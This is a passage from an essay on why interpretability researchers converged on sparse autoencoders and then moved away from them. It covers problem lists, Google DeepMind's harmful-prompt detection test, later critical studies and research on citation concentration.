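| Mid-2024 | Apollo Research's list of project ideas | Projects |
| August 2024 | Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a large free set of autoencoders | Tools |

Anthropic created Golden Gate Claude by amplifying a feature related to the Golden Gate Bridge, which made the model bring the bridge into its answers. Potts regards this as the moment the whole field committed to sparse autoencoders. He says people used "mech interp" to mean sparse autoencoders from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025, and that he met junior researchers who could not conceive of another approach. He points out that Anthropic had not compared the method with asking the model to talk about the bridge.

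The two problem lists suggest how much the field's interests had narrowed. Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* covered nine areas, including image models, game-playing systems and how models change during training, and only one was about superposition. About a year and a half later, the list by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, opened with "sparse dictionary learning", the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. It gave many ideas in this area, from better starting values to new penalties.

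Nanda's list therefore can't have pushed many people towards sparse autoencoders in particular, although it probably brought people into the field who later worked on them. Apollo's researchers wrote that earlier lists had been "very useful for people breaking into the field". Their own list came after sparse autoencoders had started to become popular, and it mostly recorded what they already wanted to do.

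A list of suggested projects can also get credit for work that would have happened without it. *A retrospective of Richard Ngo's 2022 list* checks what became of the alignment projects Ngo suggested, one of which was a list of papers for new engineers to replicate. The retrospective counts this as done because ARENA, a training course, now plays much the same role, but it does not say whether anyone at ARENA had the suggestion in mind.

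Popular video came too late to start the trend toward sparse autoencoders. Several laboratories were already training them by August 2024, when Grant Sanderson's YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown explained superposition to a general audience and briefly mentioned the method. The video may have drawn in students whose work appeared in 2025, but nobody seems to have counted such students.

### Google DeepMind's test

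In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported testing whether sparse autoencoders helped to detect prompts in which the user intends harm. These included prompts disguised with a jailbreak, a text designed to get round a model's safeguards. The team trained its classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different datasets and contained jailbreaks not seen in training.

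The baseline was a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, using weights learned from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues expected a classifier built on a few autoencoder features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

They found the opposite. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. On the unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999. Classifiers that used a single feature could not fit the training data properly. Those that used about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so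 the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

The autoencoder's features did help in one way, by leading the team to a flaw in the dataset. One of the features that best separated the two classes seemed to respond to question marks, and the team then noticed that only the harmless examples included questions. They corrected the dataset before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from the correction too.

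Smith and colleagues deprioritized fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and speculated that the field was "over-invested" in them. They said their result would not have changed their priorities on its own, but other groups had found similar problems with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models.

In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team described its move from reverse-engineering whole models to safety problems on which researchers can measure progress, and called on others to join. It wrote that in 2024 it had made "significant tactical errors" by tracking reconstruction and sparsity instead of performance on useful tasks.

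The new label spread almost immediately. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), part of an annual guide to the field, treated it as a research category in the same month. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to the post, describes a debate between "pragmatic" and "ambitious" researchers. Adopting a label takes little effort, however, and some of the people listed in the new category were presumably doing the same work as before.

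### Replies and later evidence

One reader thought the March test was unfair. A linear probe is trained to find whatever the labels define as harmful intent, but the model might use a slightly different concept, which the reader called "schmarmful" intent. An autoencoder that found the model's own concept would do worse than the probe on this test but be more useful for understanding the model. The reader suggested testing whether the autoencoder's features could predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request.

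Sam Marks of Anthropic replied that many people had wanted sparse autoencoders to give a complete and accurate inventory of a model's concepts, and that those people did have to change their minds. He had only ever treated the method as a rough way of grouping activations, and he thought it could still help where researchers can't collect data that isolates the problem. In one experiment, he and his colleagues stopped a classifier from using gender to guess people's occupations, without any examples labelled by gender. But he accepted that simply deleting words had also performed well, so the task was easier than he had thought.

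Later research has not settled the matter. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes built on autoencoder features with simple baselines under difficult conditions and found no consistent advantage. They could also match several of the apparent successes of autoencoders without using them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, while accounting for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. A team that measured only reconstruction would have thought these autoencoders were working fairly well.

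Jørgensen and Hansen partly defended the method. In January 2025 it had scored below even simple baselines on AxBench, a test of steering by Potts and his colleagues. Jørgensen and Hansen suspected that the features were poorly labelled, so they relabelled them using topic tags from posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Steering then worked nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but still not as well as a prompt. However, they kept only the features that best matched a tag and chose a separate steering strength for each, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all. Their result is therefore better evidence that some features work well than that a typical feature does.

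In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Kenny Peng and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the results. They argue that sparse autoencoders are better for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for than for acting on concepts researchers can already name. This fits the question-mark episode, though DeepMind's team suspected they could have found the fault by other means. Work on steering has also continued, as in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (November 2026).

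### Why did so many researchers choose the same method?

The early results probably account for much of the rise. Sparse autoencoders found features that people could interpret more easily than single neurons, and Anthropic then got the method to work on a commercial model. But researchers lacked evidence that these features were more useful than simpler alternatives. Kantamneni and colleagues noted that few negative results had been published before theirs, perhaps because failed attempts often go unreported.

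Cost also influenced which problems researchers chose. Potts estimates that the computing for Gemma Scope would cost between $210,000 and $350,000, not counting the cost of producing and storing the activations. Few students could pay for that, but anyone could download the result. A free tool like this makes one type of project much cheaper than the alternatives, even if nobody writes a tutorial.

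Funders may also shape the lists of problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gathered the views of about 30 researchers from 18 organisations. Apollo Research wrote the synthesis on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a research funder. Such a list can direct grants as well as students' choices, and someone who later counted projects could not tell from the count which of the two had led to them.

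Students may have chosen problems that would help them get jobs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) advertised openings on the company's interpretability team alongside preliminary results, which it asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. Someone who wanted one of those jobs had good reason to work on the team's preferred method, whatever the tutorials taught.

The method also suited people who needed to finish a paper. Researchers could change the activation function or the penalty, plot reconstruction against sparsity and report an improvement, without having to show that anyone could do something new with the features.

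The dates suggest that a public explanation was not enough by itself. The forum report set out the idea in December 2022, but the exercises and free tools came only after Anthropic's paper, published ten months later. That paper had more convincing results, a famous laboratory's name and a careful web presentation. Olah, of *Distill*, co-wrote it. Nobody can tell from this one case how much the quality of the explanation contributed.

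The end of the boom gives stronger evidence that it matters who is speaking, though this evidence comes from two people who had been on the losing side of the earlier argument. Potts says that most criticism had little effect until influential insiders began to voice it, and that opinion then swung too far the other way. A commenter on DeepMind's December post, who had been sceptical of the field for years, blamed a "genius worship culture" around Olah.

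The evidence, rather than prestige, could also explain the swing. AxBench, DeepMind's test and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues all appeared within about three months, and they would have made a reader who ignored reputations more doubtful too.

Nanda was an explainer, a toolmaker, a mentor and an employer, which makes it hard to separate the influence of each role. He wrote the reading lists and the problem list, and his team released Gemma Scope. Kantamneni and Engels did their critical study in his stream of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers. Nanda then co-wrote the March report and led the December change of direction.

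No published survey seems to have asked alignment researchers how they chose their topics. Training programmes could easily collect this information by recording what applicants want to work on before the course, what they read during it and what they are working on a year later. If a programme also assigned participants different problem lists at random, it could measure the effect of the lists directly.

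### Concentration in large fields

Studies of science as a whole show that attention can narrow without any one explainer causing it. In a 2021 paper in *PNAS*, Johan Chu and James Evans examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field produced about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it produced 100,000. In large fields the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year.

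Chu and Evans suggest that people who face too many papers fall back on well-known work. Explainers could make this worse by all discussing the same papers, or reduce it by making unfamiliar ones easier to read. The study measures citations and field size but has no data on explainers, so it can't show which they do. Alignment research is also far smaller than the largest fields in the study, although machine learning is not.

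Language models may add to the concentration when researchers ask them what to read. In 2024 Andres Algaba and colleagues removed the references from machine-learning papers and asked models including GPT-4 to supply them. The real papers the models named were more highly cited than the original references, even after allowing for differences such as year and venue. In a larger 2025 study, the same group had GPT-4o generate 274,951 references for 10,000 papers in many fields and found the same pattern.

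These experiments measured what older models recalled without searching, so the results may not apply to current systems that look papers up. They also didn't test whether anyone followed the suggestions. Models may favour papers that many explainers discussed, since posts and tutorials are part of their training data, but highly cited papers also appear often in that data because other papers mention them.

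The matched comparison of papers that AK and Komatsuzaki shared can't show whether explainers steer researchers' choice of problems either. The pairs were matched on topic, so if the two curators had drawn the whole field from one topic to another, citations of both papers in a pair would have changed together, and the comparison would have missed the shift.

### How explainers can widen a field

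Informal outlets also bring attention to people and ideas that a field might otherwise ignore. For example, nostalgebraist needed no affiliation to publish the logit lens, and it still reached papers and a university course. The December 2022 report presented sparse autoencoders to interpretability researchers before Anthropic's paper did.

A problem list can spread researchers across different problems as well as draw them to the same ones. One reader turned Nanda's list into a spreadsheet so that newcomers could sort the problems, find collaborators and avoid duplicating one another's work. Nanda also promoted the list in a talk whose audience included many people who knew little about the field. Some of them may have gone on to study interpretability instead of a more crowded subject. If they would otherwise have worked on a more neglected part of alignment, though, their choice would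 narrow alignment research.

Informal publication also helped the criticism spread. Smith and colleagues posted their negative results because they didn't think the results were a good fit for a paper. LessWrong's curators then promoted the post, partly because it reported negative results.

A commenter on the same post described experiments from the 2023 MATS programme with a very simple method, which averages the activations for each of two classes and subtracts one average from the other. The resulting direction worked well for both classifying and steering. These results appeared only as one figure in a larger paper, at about the time sparse autoencoders were becoming popular, and the commenter thought the method was still under-explored.
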